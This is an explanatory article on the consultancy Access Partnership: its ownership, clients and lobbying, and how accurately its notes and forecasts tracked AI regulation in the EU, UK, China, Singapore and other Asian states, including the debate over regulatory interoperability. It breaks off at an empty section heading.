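# Access Partnership's analysis and tracking of AI regulation across jurisdictions

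## What Access Partnership is and how it follows AI rules

Access Partnership is a public policy consultancy headquartered in London. It advises technology companies, governments and international organisations on regulation, and publishes notes, newsletters and annual forecasts about government rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Those rules multiplied after late 2022, when generative AI, which produces text and images on request, came into wide use. Before then, most governments had relied on national strategies and voluntary guidelines. Binding law came later, according to *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), an academic study of AI regulation. A company that sells an AI product in ten countries may now have to follow ten sets of rules, and consultancies like Access Partnership earn part of their income by tracking them.

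Nobody outside the firm appears to have published an evaluation of its AI work, so any judgement of it has to rest on comparing the firm's own texts with laws, official documents and independent studies.

### Founding, owners and size

The company dates from August 1999, according to Endole's *Aa Access Partnership Limited*, a summary of its UK filings. Greg Francis founded it and was still chief executive in early 2025. Telecommunications was a large part of its business long before AI was. Houlihan Lokey, which advised the firm on its 2022 sale, described its customers as "blue-chip technology and telecom clients", and the firm still sells advice on radio spectrum and satellite licensing.

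Private equity firms have owned most of Access Partnership since 2019. Mobeus invested £13 million that November, when the firm had 57 employees and annual revenue of £11 million. In July 2022, Mobeus sold the business to Mayfair Equity Partners for 4.4 times its money. Bdaily's *Mobeus delivers 4.4x MoC and 64% IRR on sale of Access Partnership* (2022) reported 120 employees by then and forecast revenue of more than £25 million for the year. The official UK register, Companies House's *AA ACCESS PARTNERSHIP LIMITED*, shows that a holding company, Project Donna Bidco, has at least 75% of the votes.

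Endole's later figures, a turnover of £16.65 million and 82 employees for 2023, are well below those from the sale, probably because they cover one UK company and leave out subsidiaries abroad. Access Partnership's staff page from mid-2025, *People are at the heart of our business*, gives a headcount of 140.

Much of the growth came from purchases in Asia. In June 2021 the firm acquired TRPC, a Singapore research and advisory company (Access Partnership, 2021). That November it acquired AlphaBeta, an economics consultancy also in Singapore, which the firm said brought its staff in the city to about 45 (Access Partnership, 2021). On 2 April 2025 it acquired Asia Group Advisors, adding more than 40 policy specialists in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Access Partnership (2025) described the result as Asia's "preeminent public policy consultancy". Consultancy.asia's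 *Asia Group Advisors acquired by global player Access Partnership* (2025) lists the firm's existing hubs as London, Brussels, Washington, Abu Dhabi, Singapore and Gauteng in South Africa. Since the April 2025 purchase, the firm can draw on local staff when it writes about AI rules in countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam.

Two months later Gordon Tempest-Hay replaced Francis as chief executive, and Francis became a vice chair of the board. Tempest-Hay came from strategic communications, and Access Partnership (2025) presented that background as "a major upgrade" to what it could offer clients.

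The firm has also changed how it describes its purpose. Its podcast page, *AI Dreams*, gives the mission as access to new technologies for everyone, with fair competition and consumer choice. By July 2026 Access Partnership (2026) was calling itself "the frontier consultancy getting innovation into market faster", which adds speed and leaves out fairness. One shouldn't read too much into a slogan, but the later description is closer to what the firm sells.

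### Who pays

Access Partnership's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists the firm's current services, which include monitoring AI rules around the world, drawing up compliance plans (for the EU's AI Act, for example), estimating the economic value of AI, and "policy advocacy and market access". The last of these means running campaigns and meeting officials to win approvals, incentives and entry to markets. The firm therefore reports on AI rules, helps companies comply with them and lobbies over their content. It also helps write some of them. In one case study on the page, an unnamed multilateral organisation hired the firm to define ethical AI principles and build a governance tool for a region.

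Most of the case studies don't name the client, but Google is the main exception. Access Partnership's *Supporting Google's mission to improve lives* lists about fifty publications, some of them translations or repeats, on the economic value of Google, its cloud service, its app store and AI in countries from Fiji to Greece. One title contains the words "Google-commissioned" and more than a dozen others include "with Google", but the rest don't indicate who paid for the work. Silva (2024), writing as head of Google Australia in *AI to drive $280 billion in growth for Australia*, introduces the $280 billion figure from one such report as "new research by Access Partnership". The article later says that the analysis is part of Google Australia's own economic impact report, but it doesn't use the word "commissioned".

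Lobbying returns name four more of the firm's clients. Lobbying.ie's *Access Partnership (A A ACCESS PARTNERSHIP LIMITED)* (2022) records that the firm joined Ireland's public register in September 2022 and gave telecommunications as its main activity. One return on Lobbying.ie lists Meta's Irish company as the client for an email and a follow-up call. Another lists DocuSign, the electronic signature company, and a meeting at the European Parliament in Brussels on 25 February 2026. A third names the identity-software company Okta, and a fourth the satellite operator Iridium. In both cases the firm was trying to arrange a meeting at Ireland's mission to the EU, and Iridium's never took place. The published extracts do not give the subjects of the lobbying, so they don't show whether any of it concerned AI.

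Web searches found no entry for the firm in the EU Transparency Register, where lobbyists who deal with the EU institutions declare their clients, and no US lobbying filing, though this is weak evidence that none exists. In Britain, Consolidate's *Access Partnership*, a compilation of political finance records, lists one item: £1,834 for a member of parliament's flights and hotel in Saudi Arabia in 2025, for a panel at a conference of telecoms regulators.

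The firm's reliance on paying clients affects some of its statements about AI law more than others. It has good reason to get dates, thresholds and fines right, because it could lose a client who misses a deadline over a careless note. It has less reason to explain why a law might be worth its cost, because few paying clients want to hear that. Readers also have reason to be cautious about its choice of subjects, since it is more likely to write about a rule that worries exporters than one that protects tenants or job applicants.

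The firm also has an opposing incentive, because a consultancy that sells compliance plans gets more business when rules differ across countries, while companies want foreign rules to be few and similar. When the firm argues for harmonised regulation, it serves its clients but, to some extent, reduces demand for its own services.

Not everything Access Partnership publishes takes the position one would predict. In a talk in June 2023, William Webb, then the firm's chief technology officer, criticised both the EU's and the UK's plans. He also warned that countries might compete for AI investment by promising ever weaker regulation, and he argued for a global regulator. The firm released the talk on its podcast, where it also advertises its ability to "anticipate future regulations".

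### What it publishes

Access Partnership's basic publication is the Access Alert, a short note on a single event, such as a new law, a bill or a consultation. An alert starts with the event, explains what the new text would require, comments on it for businesses and usually ends by offering the firm's advice. For example, an alert in the index of the firm's *AI Policy Lab*, on the ChatGPT task force that European data protection authorities set up in 2023, opens with the date, 13 April, and a clause on what the European Data Protection Board is. Another, on the 2025 World Health Assembly, turns almost immediately to "next steps for industry". Alerts also cover subjects other than AI. In early June 2025, four of the eight latest pieces on the firm's home page were alerts, covering Asia-Pacific trade, spoofed phone calls in Sweden, global health and connectivity in South Africa.

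The site files alerts under "Opinion" alongside signed articles that argue a position, so readers can't tell from the label whether a piece is reporting or advocacy. Access Partnership may also be phasing out the alert format. None of the twelve latest titles in its *Explore our opinions*, from April and May 2026, is labelled an alert, though several of the pieces serve the same purpose, including one on Saudi Arabia's steps on AI governance.

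In spring 2023 the firm launched its AI Policy Lab, a programme of newsletters, articles and events. The first issue of its *AI Newsletter* covers government news, then industry news, followed by recommended reading and notices for two events, one of them a closed-door meeting in Washington. The issue ends with a list of contributors by region.

Access Partnership's item on the UK government's AI white paper of March 2023 is typical of its reporting. It lists the date and issuing department, followed by the aims in the government's own terms, five numbered principles, and the tasks the government has set itself. This information is useful and easy to check. The item includes no objections to the policy or comments from its critics.

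The free newsletter also advertises a fuller product. Above the news, that issue offered readers a sample AI Policy Report, with legislative updates and an analysis of risks and opportunities for January to March 2023. It invited anyone who wanted "a comprehensive overview of global or regional policy developments" to email a named member of staff.

Access Partnership's longer publications include white papers and an annual forecast, Tech Policy Trends. The forecast predates the generative AI boom, and Journal of Cyber Policy's *Access Partnership’s 2019 Tech Policy Trends Study Points to Disruption Through AI* describes an edition that already had AI among its main themes. Because the forecasts are dated, they are the easiest of the firm's publications to check against events. Each white paper covers one industry. In the healthcare paper, Access Partnership surveys how regions and companies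 are positioning themselves, then sets out the compliance questions that hospitals and suppliers will face. Some articles introduce one of the firm's products. In one about staff who use AI tools without their employer's knowledge, Access Partnership concludes that organisations lack "operational infrastructure" and offers to supply it through its BASE programme, an audit followed by a usage policy.

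Events have grown in importance. In January 2026 the firm began a series called AI Policy to Practice Labs. The first was held in Washington with the Atlantic Council, a think tank, and the second in London ten days later. Access Partnership's *From AI Strategy to Implementation* (2026) summarises the first, and its *From AI Principles to AI Impact* (2026) summarises the second. The firm also has its own think tank, the Access Partnership Institute. On the institute's page, Access Partnership promises editorial independence and research that is "self-funded or transparently grant-supported", but it also invites enquiries about commissioned work in the contact section. Some projects may be self-funded or grant-supported and others commissioned, so a reader would have to check each publication.

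### A stream of notes, set beside two other methods

Access Partnership does not seem to keep a public database of AI laws. In early 2026, the site menu on its *Explore our insights* page linked to expertise, work, careers and contact details, and its publications were listed by date. The firm sells continuous monitoring of AI rules as a service and claims to work across "more than 200 jurisdictions". The public sees only its dated notes, so "tracking" here refers to those notes.

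An archive of alerts is a poor tool for finding out which countries currently require labels on AI-generated images. Each alert describes a law as it stood on the day of writing, and a bill may have changed or failed since. If there is no alert on Peru, that could mean that Peru has no rule or that nobody at the firm wrote about it. The archive is much better for history, because it preserves what a well-connected observer thought a law would do before its effects were known, which a constantly updated table would overwrite.

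The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for people who work on privacy and AI compliance, has a conventional tracker, the *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*. In it, Simpson, Denney and colleagues arrange laws and policies by jurisdiction in a chart, a map and a directory, with a comprehensive update in early 2026. They state that they cover only some jurisdictions, and not every initiative within those, and they ask readers to send in what is missing. Only members can see the detail. The tracker suits the question about image labels, provided that the country is on the list and the last update was recent. It is less useful for comparing the strength of two laws, because it can list a voluntary strategy alongside a statute with fines.

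*Comparing Apples to Oranges* addresses that last problem. It scores five instruments: the EU's AI Act, a 2023 US executive order, China's interim measures on generative AI, and bills from Canada and Brazil. Each is scored on eleven fixed criteria: adoption status, novelty, the maturity of the surrounding digital law, reach, enforcement, sanctions, operationalisation, international cooperation, stakeholder consultation, regulatory approach and regulatory focus. The researchers chose criteria that leave little room for discretion and interviewed regulators and independent experts in each place. They excluded anything voluntary, on the grounds that people who mistake guidance for law will think they are better protected than they are. Their example of a policy that is called regulation but is not law is the UK's "pro-innovation approach", which created no binding duties at the time.

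This rigour limits how much the study covers and how long it stays current. It includes only five jurisdictions, and its rule against voluntary frameworks excludes much of what governments in Asia have done. By the time it came out, President Trump had revoked the US order and Canada's bill had lapsed, both in January 2025. The researchers respond that the criteria will outlast the laws, which seems right, but somebody has to keep applying them as laws change.

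### The EU AI Act and some terms

Nearly everything the firm writes about AI mentions the EU AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices, are legal if the provider manages risks, keeps documentation, allows for human oversight and passes an assessment before sale. For a third group, the Act requires only disclosure. Chatbot users, for example, must know that they are dealing with a machine. Other uses face few new obligations. The Act separately requires makers of general-purpose models, the large systems that other companies build products on, to document each model, publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for respecting copyright. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks,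 reduce them and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. In 2026 the EU postponed and simplified parts of the Act through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

*Risk-based* rules impose heavier duties where the possible harm is greater. The EU AI Act is risk-based and also *horizontal*, meaning that one law covers the whole economy, whereas the UK has preferred *sector-specific* rules from existing regulators. *Light-touch* regulation imposes few binding duties and relies on existing law, guidance and *voluntary frameworks*, which carry no legal penalty. Singapore's testing toolkit AI Verify is one such framework. Any of these approaches has to divide responsibility along the *AI value chain*, which runs from the developer of a model through the integrator and the seller to the organisation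 that uses it.

The firm's favourite term is *interoperability*, which here means the degree to which compliance work done for one country's rules also counts under another's. Governments often begin with a *crosswalk*, a table that matches one framework's requirements to another's. A crosswalk can save a compliance team weeks of reading, but it does not oblige either regulator to accept documents prepared for the other.

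## 2022 and 2023: reporting new rules and calling for interoperability

Access Partnership published *Accountability in the EU AI Act* in 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared. The firm asked who should answer for an AI system's decisions when even its developers can't predict them. Its example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go with moves that surprised its developers. The firm wrote that the draft Act made developers and manufacturers responsible, and that small companies would not be able to manage the "liability burden". It thought that requiring an explanation of each decision might help to find who was at fault, but would also be too expensive. It asked lawmakers for a "transparent, affordable process" but did not describe one.

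"Liability" was the wrong word for much of this burden, because the draft set conditions for selling an AI system and fines for breaking them but did not settle who compensates a person the system harms. The firm also did not address who else would bear the harm if a small developer were not held responsible for a faulty hiring tool. Quite possibly, it would be the rejected applicant.

The article ended by predicting that the Act would become a model for other regions, as the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) had. Scholars call this the *Brussels effect*, in which EU rules spread because companies apply them everywhere or other states copy them. But eighteen months later, Access Partnership's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2023) reported that the EU had lobbied officials in at least ten Asian countries to follow the Act and had met a "lukewarm response". Many of those governments preferred to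 wait or wanted something more flexible.

By early 2023 the firm was already less sure. Access Partnership's *The future of AI policy* (2023), which introduced that year's Tech Policy Trends, described AI regulation as "highly fragmented". The firm thought the AI Act could become the first AI law from a major governing body later that year. Negotiators reached a deal in December, but the Act was not yet law, and China already had binding rules on generative AI. Much of the rest of the paper consists of questions, such as whether the Act could "set a template for global standardisation", so it contains few predictions that can be checked.

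### The 2023 coverage by jurisdiction

ChatGPT's first legal trouble in Europe came from privacy law. In its spring newsletter, Access Partnership reported that Italy's data protection authority had temporarily banned the service. The authority found no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train the model, and no age checks to protect minors. OpenAI had 20 days to respond or face a fine of up to 4% of its global revenue. The next issue, *AI-Related Policy Developments* (2023), reported that Spain had also opened an investigation.

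Access Partnership's coverage of the AI Act was quick and mostly accurate. *European Parliament Agrees Amendments to Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) reported that the lead committees had voted on 11 May for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, whether live or on recorded footage. The firm expected arguments over facial recognition, open-source software and generative AI, and noted that Spain, which was about to chair the negotiations, wanted a deal by the end of the year.

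Negotiators reached a deal on the EU AI Act on 8 December 2023. Access Partnership's *Landmark agreement reached on EU AI Act* (2023), published three days later, listed the bans, the maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of global turnover, and a general two-year period for compliance. It also warned that the text could still change. It correctly listed the exceptions for police, who could use live identification for certain defined purposes and search recordings for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes. But it did not mention that Parliament had wanted a much wider ban, which the firm had covered in its May alert.

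The UK took a different route. Its white paper of 29 March 2023 proposed no immediate legislation and asked existing regulators to apply five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The UK government would support regulators with central guidance, a register of AI risks and places to test new systems. It also promised to support interoperability with other countries' rules. The Competition and Markets Authority soon began a review of foundation models, also called general-purpose models. Access Partnership's *UK Government Requests Regulatory Assessment of Large Language Models and Generative AI* explained that the authority would study competition and consumer protection and then propose principles for the market. Under the UK's sector-specific approach, companies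 had to watch several regulators, none of which had yet issued a binding AI rule.

In the US, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, asked the public on 11 April how to check that AI systems are trustworthy. Access Partnership's *Biden Administration Seeks Public Comments on AI Accountability Policies* (2023) described the request's aims in terms that match NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023). The alert also named 18 states, along with the District of Columbia, where legislators had introduced AI bills, and warned of a patchwork like the one in US privacy law. It closed by advertising the firm's record of helping clients draft comments. It gave the deadline as Saturday 10 June, whereas *Biden Administration Seeks Comment on How To Improve AI Accountability* (2023), from the law firm Perkins Coie,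 gave Monday 12 June.

The firm's work on Southeast Asia went beyond reporting and was for two quite different clients. Digital Prosperity for Asia, a coalition of Asian digital companies, commissioned a paper that was published in April 2023. Access Partnership used it to recommend five priorities to governments. In order, they were favourable policies on cloud computing and data flows, training, help for small businesses, ethical principles and risk-based regulation.

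Access Partnership's *Responsible AI in Southeast Asia* (2023) described the client for the second project as "an international development agency". The finished brief, Access Partnership's *Responsible AI in Southeast Asia* (2024), identifies the client as the US Agency for International Development, which worked with the contractor DAI and the secretariat of ASEAN, the regional association of states. The researchers found national AI plans, policies or strategies in six of eleven countries. They also found overlapping initiatives, agencies with unclear mandates, and governments that ranked responsible AI below projects likely to attract venture capital. That last finding is much less comfortable for industry than anything in the summary of the April paper. ASEAN (2025) built its responsible AI roadmap for 2025 to 2030 on the brief's regional survey and benchmarking framework.

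### China's rules on generative AI

On 13 July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Access Partnership's *China unveils final version of generative AI rules* (2023) explained that the measures would take effect on 15 August and cover services that generate text, pictures, audio or video for the Chinese public. Providers would have to undergo a security review and register with the government. If they found illegal content, they would have to remove it, improve the algorithm and report it to the authorities. They would also need safeguards to stop minors becoming addicted.

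The firm then compared the text with the April 2023 draft. The regulator had dropped fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and a three-month period for dealing with problematic content. Officials promised an "inclusive and prudent" attitude and a "graded" approach.

Most of this agrees with *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025), which gives the same dates and the same seven government bodies. The paper also describes a change that the firm missed. The April draft was not limited to services for the public, whereas the final Measures exempt research and business applications that the public doesn't use directly. This was probably the most important difference between the two texts for a foreign company selling software to Chinese businesses. The firm also made the draft's three-month deadline sound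 lenient by calling it a "grace period". According to Zou and Zhang, the draft required providers to fine-tune their models within three months of discovering unlawful content.

The July alert also omits the requirement to adhere to socialist values, which a foreign developer might find the hardest to meet with an existing model. The World Economic Forum (2023) included this requirement in its short summary of the rules, and the firm's own April newsletter had mentioned socialist values in connection with the draft.

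The alert also made the rules look simpler than they were. Under Article 17, the security assessment and algorithm filing apply to services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people, which a general chatbot can do but a narrow tool may not. The regulator removed the fines, but Article 21 still lets authorities punish breaches under existing cybersecurity and data laws, and suspend a service in serious cases. Someone who read only the alert could have concluded the Measures were close to voluntary.

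A Chinese standards committee issued voluntary guidelines on labelling AI-generated content in August 2023 and security requirements for training data and models in February 2024. Labelling became mandatory in September 2025, and an amended Cybersecurity Law with a provision on AI took effect in January 2026. Zou and Zhang had earlier described this practice of testing voluntary or interim rules before making firmer ones.

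### The argument for interoperability

By mid-2023, Access Partnership had described five jurisdictions whose approaches to AI regulation had little in common beyond their vocabulary. Its alert *The global rise of AI frameworks to keep AI fair and responsible* proposed a remedy. The alert is undated, but its post number on the firm's website falls between those of items from 11 May and 8 August 2023.

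The firm first compared the ethics frameworks of the US, the EU and Singapore, which all call for transparency, fairness and a human-centred approach. It then found a similar overlap between UNESCO's framework and the one from the G20 and OECD, which both cover human-centred values, safety, transparency, accountability and inclusive growth. The firm welcomed this activity but worried that separate lists of principles "may lead to confusion" and delay interoperability. It therefore asked governments and others to harmonise the frameworks and agree on common principles.

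The evidence only weakly supports the conclusion. If the frameworks already share their principles, another common list would add little, and any delay for companies must have another cause. The firm gave no example of a company that the lists had confused. Ethics frameworks are voluntary, so a company would not be fined for misreading one.

The frameworks also overlap less than a table of their headings suggests. The IAPP's *Preparing for AI regulations* compares what two of them mean by fairness. The OECD asks for respect for the rule of law and human rights, with safeguards such as room for human decisions. UNESCO emphasizes making the benefits of AI available to everyone. A bank could satisfy much of the OECD's version by letting staff overrule automated refusals, and still fall short of UNESCO's because disabled customers can't use its app.

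Access Partnership's chief executive made a similar point that October, but he also noticed a difficulty that the alert had not mentioned, which is that people can agree on a phrase and expect different things from it. Francis (2023), in *Tech Policy Exchange 2023*, imagined how someone in Malaysia would read the voluntary commitments that US technology companies had made at the White House. A promise to research "societal risks" would sound to them like help for office workers in Manchester and San Francisco, while their own worries were child hunger and ethnic and religious tension. Francis still hoped to see a firmer version of the commitments in place worldwide within fifteen years.

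Keith (2024) offers some independent support for the first half of the firm's argument. It compared the AI policies of Southeast Asian states outside the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, with those of its members, and found them "largely compatible, despite key differences". Compatibility only means that a company can obey both sets of rules, though, and it may still have to duplicate compliance work.

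### One chatbot in three countries

Suppose that a company had offered the same general chatbot to the public in China, the UK and Singapore in autumn 2023. Its main obligations would have been these:

- In China, the company needed a security assessment and had to file details of its algorithm. It had to keep the output in line with socialist values, remove and report illegal content, improve the model afterwards, and protect minors from addiction.
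- In the UK, it needed no AI licence, and the white paper's principles did not bind it. Data protection law did. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the data protection regulator expected businesses to show how they had dealt with risks in context, since a chatbot for a cinema raises different questions from one for a sexual health clinic.
- In Singapore, personal data law applied, but again the company needed no AI licence. It could volunteer for AI Verify, which the Singapore research school RSIS (2023) describes as a mix of technical tests and process checks. The 2023 toolkit could not test large language models, so it would have been of limited use for a chatbot.

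Singapore was trying to fill that gap. PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) announced a body to develop testing tools, along with a discussion paper on generative AI. Access Partnership later joined the foundation, whose *What Our General Members Say* includes its endorsement, so it is connected to one of the frameworks it writes about.

The company could have used its records of training data and safety tests in any country, and a privacy assessment written for the UK would have covered many of the same questions in Singapore. But none of this would have replaced the Chinese filing, and a filter built for China would have blocked answers that were legal in London. The UK and Singapore were easier to align, but neither yet required much AI-specific paperwork, so aligning them would have saved a company little.

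That November, all three governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which did not change anything on the list above. Access Partnership's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) attributed the declaration to 28 nations.

### A better case, and who might lose from it

Researchers outside the firm have since made a stronger case for interoperability. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as "intentional overlap and consistency between rules", for example when several countries write the same technical standard into their regulations. A shared standard is more promising than a shared list of principles because it can specify documents and tests that more than one regulator might accept.

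A shorter article, *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), recommends that governments refer to standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. It also proposes cross-border trials under regulators' supervision, AI provisions in trade agreements, and open technical standards that let AI systems work together. It doesn't call for identical laws. If the UK and Singapore both accepted certification to one standard, the chatbot company could pay for a single audit.

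Their best argument is about small companies. Reading ten sets of rules costs a start-up about as much as it costs Google, but Google can spread the expense over far more sales. Interoperable rules would reduce this duplicated work without excusing small developers from responsibility, which also makes the proposal better than the one in the firm's 2022 article.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. Faveri and colleagues cite an estimate from APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, that interoperable frameworks could increase cross-border AI services by 11% to 44% a year. This suggests a benefit, but the range is too wide for a government to judge how much to give up for it. They also imagine a healthcare algorithm that breaks US state laws "permitting broader biometric data collection" by following strict EU data rules, but a company doesn't break a law by declining to do something the law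 permits.

Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, paid for the longer report, and two Microsoft employees sat on its advisory group. Of the four researchers, Shank is a former Microsoft executive, Whitt spent more than eleven years at Google, and Dawson works for a company that sells AI assessments and insurance. The four declare no conflicts of interest and state that the findings are their own. The people making the argument, like Access Partnership's clients, come largely from the industry that would save money, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

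People whom the rules protect may see interoperability differently, because when two countries align their laws, the stricter one may have to give up some protections. The nearest recent example concerns simplification within the EU, so it is only indirect evidence. According to EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act simplification position*, the European Disability Forum objected that the Digital Omnibus on AI removed several obligations and weakened fundamental rights. One change lets companies process sensitive personal data without individual consent to detect and correct bias. The Forum accepts that the aim is fairer AI but objects to such broad access to the data.

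Access Partnership has also presented the case for separate national rules. At its November 2024 webinar, summarised in *What's next for AI global governance?* (2024), the AI governance executive Var Shankar argued that separate rules let countries respond to their own cultures and social needs. But they also have a drawback for the public. In 2023, William Webb warned of a race to weaker rules and argued for more coordination. He suggested quality marks like Britain's Kitemark as a reward for companies that comply.

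A common minimum would deal with much of the objection, because any country could still demand more. It would save companies less than a common maximum, since they would have to check every country for extra duties. But a common maximum would stop governments from adding their own protections. In its 2023 alert, Access Partnership called for harmonisation without choosing between the two.

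## 2024: forecasts about the EU AI Act, the UK and Asia, and what happened

Access Partnership published *Tech Policy Trends 2024* on 24 January 2024, after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act but before the European Parliament's final vote. The report forecasts how far the law's influence will reach. It is easier to check than the 2023 edition because it makes several plain predictions, one of them with a deadline. It also explains more carefully than the firm had before who should be responsible when an AI system causes harm.

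### Which company should bear which duty

Most organisations buy AI tools or build products on top of someone else's, so a law that covers only developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) misses many of the companies in between. Access Partnership wanted policymakers to assign responsibility for each risk to the company best able to reduce it. Under this approach, companies that deal directly with the people whose data a system uses would protect those people's data rights, and companies that manage the datasets and training would deal with bias in the model.

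This is a version of risk-based regulation, but the firm also asked who could prevent the harm. The argument is better than the one in its 2022 article, where the firm objected to the burden on small developers without saying who should bear it instead.

Two Asian governments had already moved beyond the two-way split. Singapore's advisory guidelines of July 2023, on personal data in AI systems, separated custom systems, where the customer takes part in the design, from commercial off-the-shelf products. Japan's draft guidelines for businesses, from that September, had up to five categories:

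- developers of AI algorithms
- companies that train models
- companies that implement AI systems or services
- service providers that use AI
- organisations that use AI in their own operations, either to serve outsiders or internally

For the fourth category, Japan focused its safeguards on data protection and the system's inputs and outputs, and left the system itself to others.

If a bank buys a ready-made chatbot to answer questions on its website, this is an off-the-shelf purchase in Singapore's terms, because the bank had no hand in the design. Under Access Partnership's argument, the bank would tell customers what happens to their data, answer requests to see or delete it, and decide which account records the chatbot can read. The developer would test whether the model treats people differently based on traits such as the dialect they write in, since the bank has neither the training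 data nor any way to retrain the model. Japan's draft uses five categories, which describe the industry better than two but leave more room for dispute over where a company belongs. The bank, for example, might belong in the fourth or the fifth.

Now suppose the chatbot steers customers who write poor English towards more expensive loans. The fault may lie in the training, but the developer can't see the conversations. They are visible to the bank, which chose to connect the chatbot to its loan products. Neither company could find and fix the problem alone, so a law would have to give duties to both and make them share information. Access Partnership didn't discuss cases like this, which are probably common.

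Its example about data rights is also weaker than it looks, because Italy's objection to ChatGPT in 2023 was partly about how OpenAI had collected its training data, which a bank further along the value chain could not have fixed. Leaving data rights to whichever company faces the customer would suit model developers, including Google and Meta, which have both been clients of the firm. The other half of the argument would go against developers' interests, though, because it makes them responsible for bias.

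The article also reported a warning from the G7's competition authorities that "incumbent tech firms" could use their control of data and computing power against rivals. Access Partnership drew a conclusion about competition policy, but the warning also matters for the value chain. If only a few companies can build large models, their customers have little power to negotiate over who pays when something goes wrong.

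### The AI Act as a global standard

The firm forecast that the AI Act would not set the global standard. Many draft laws elsewhere were less strict and banned nothing outright. South Korea's bill was more flexible about high-risk systems, Australia's proposals had looser tiers, and Thailand's draft put the growth of domestic industry first. The firm also discussed again the EU's 2023 lobbying in Asia, when Singapore and the Philippines replied that regulation would be premature.

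*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) separates the Brussels effect on other governments from its effect on companies, and the forecast has to be checked against both.

Three Asian countries have passed AI laws since the forecast, and they differ in how much they took from Brussels:

- Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 is the furthest from the EU's. Simpson and colleagues call it "light touch": it encourages companies to cooperate with the government, which can name those that use AI to violate human rights.
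- South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, it covers only high-impact AI, the safety of the most capable models, and transparency for generative AI.
- Vietnam's law took effect on 1 March 2026. Much of it comes from the AI Act, according to the law firm note Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. It sorts systems into three levels of risk, and providers must classify their own before deployment, as VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework* explains.

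Observers disagree about how closely South Korea followed the EU. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* places the law "in the footsteps" of the EU's and Colorado's, while the Korean news service AJP reported that its approach "diverges sharply from Brussels". Both descriptions seem fair, because South Korea borrowed heavier duties for riskier uses but made its law less severe. A company that fails to label generative AI there faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,400), according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. The EU's maximum for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of turnover. The US International Trade Administration adds that the Korean ministry is pursuing "minimum regulation" and will generally defer fines for at least a year.

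Vietnam is an exception to the forecast, and more could follow. Crum lists California's 2018 law and Brazil's 2020 law among the laws that drew on the EU's 2016 data protection regulation, so legislatures can take years to copy EU rules. The cool reception for EU lobbyists in 2023 was therefore not strong evidence of what Asian parliaments would do later.

There is less evidence about companies' behaviour. In August 2025, Crum thought it was too early to judge the effect empirically, but gave reasons to expect a weak one. A company can vary an AI product by country more easily than it can split a social network, and much of the Act sets out procedures whose content depends on later standards. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, agrees that the effect is weaker than it was for online platforms, and notes that many countries now want their own models, trained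 on their own languages. Both are arguing about what is likely, and neither measured how many companies apply the Act outside Europe.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU then delayed the largest part of the Act, the rules on high-risk systems, which take up 44 of its 113 articles by Crum's count. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

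The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its recitals that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment systems. Companies would otherwise have had to comply before anyone had told them exactly how. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) gives the final vote as 423 for, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component, which takes some systems out of the high-risk class, and require companies to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. Other changes make the Act stricter. A ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material began on 2 December 2026, and the Commission's AI Office gained wider supervisory powers. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called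 the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. White & Case similarly told companies that they had more time but not materially less to do.

The delay affects only some of the duties that could apply to the bank's chatbot. Since 2 August 2026, its provider has had to make sure that customers in the EU know they are talking to a machine. Wolf Theiss' *AI Omnibus comes into force* lists this duty among those the Omnibus left unchanged. If the bank also used the system to decide who gets a loan, the system would be high-risk, because the European Commission's *AI Act* puts credit scoring in that class, and the heavier duties would not apply until December 2027. South Korea's law already covers loan screening, so borrowers there gained this protection, at least on paper, almost two years before borrowers in the EU are due to.

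Access Partnership's forecast has held so far. No major economy has adopted the AI Act in full, and nobody will be able to see how its central rules work in practice until the end of 2027. That is partly because the EU postponed its own law, which the article didn't anticipate.

### Harmonisation without consensus

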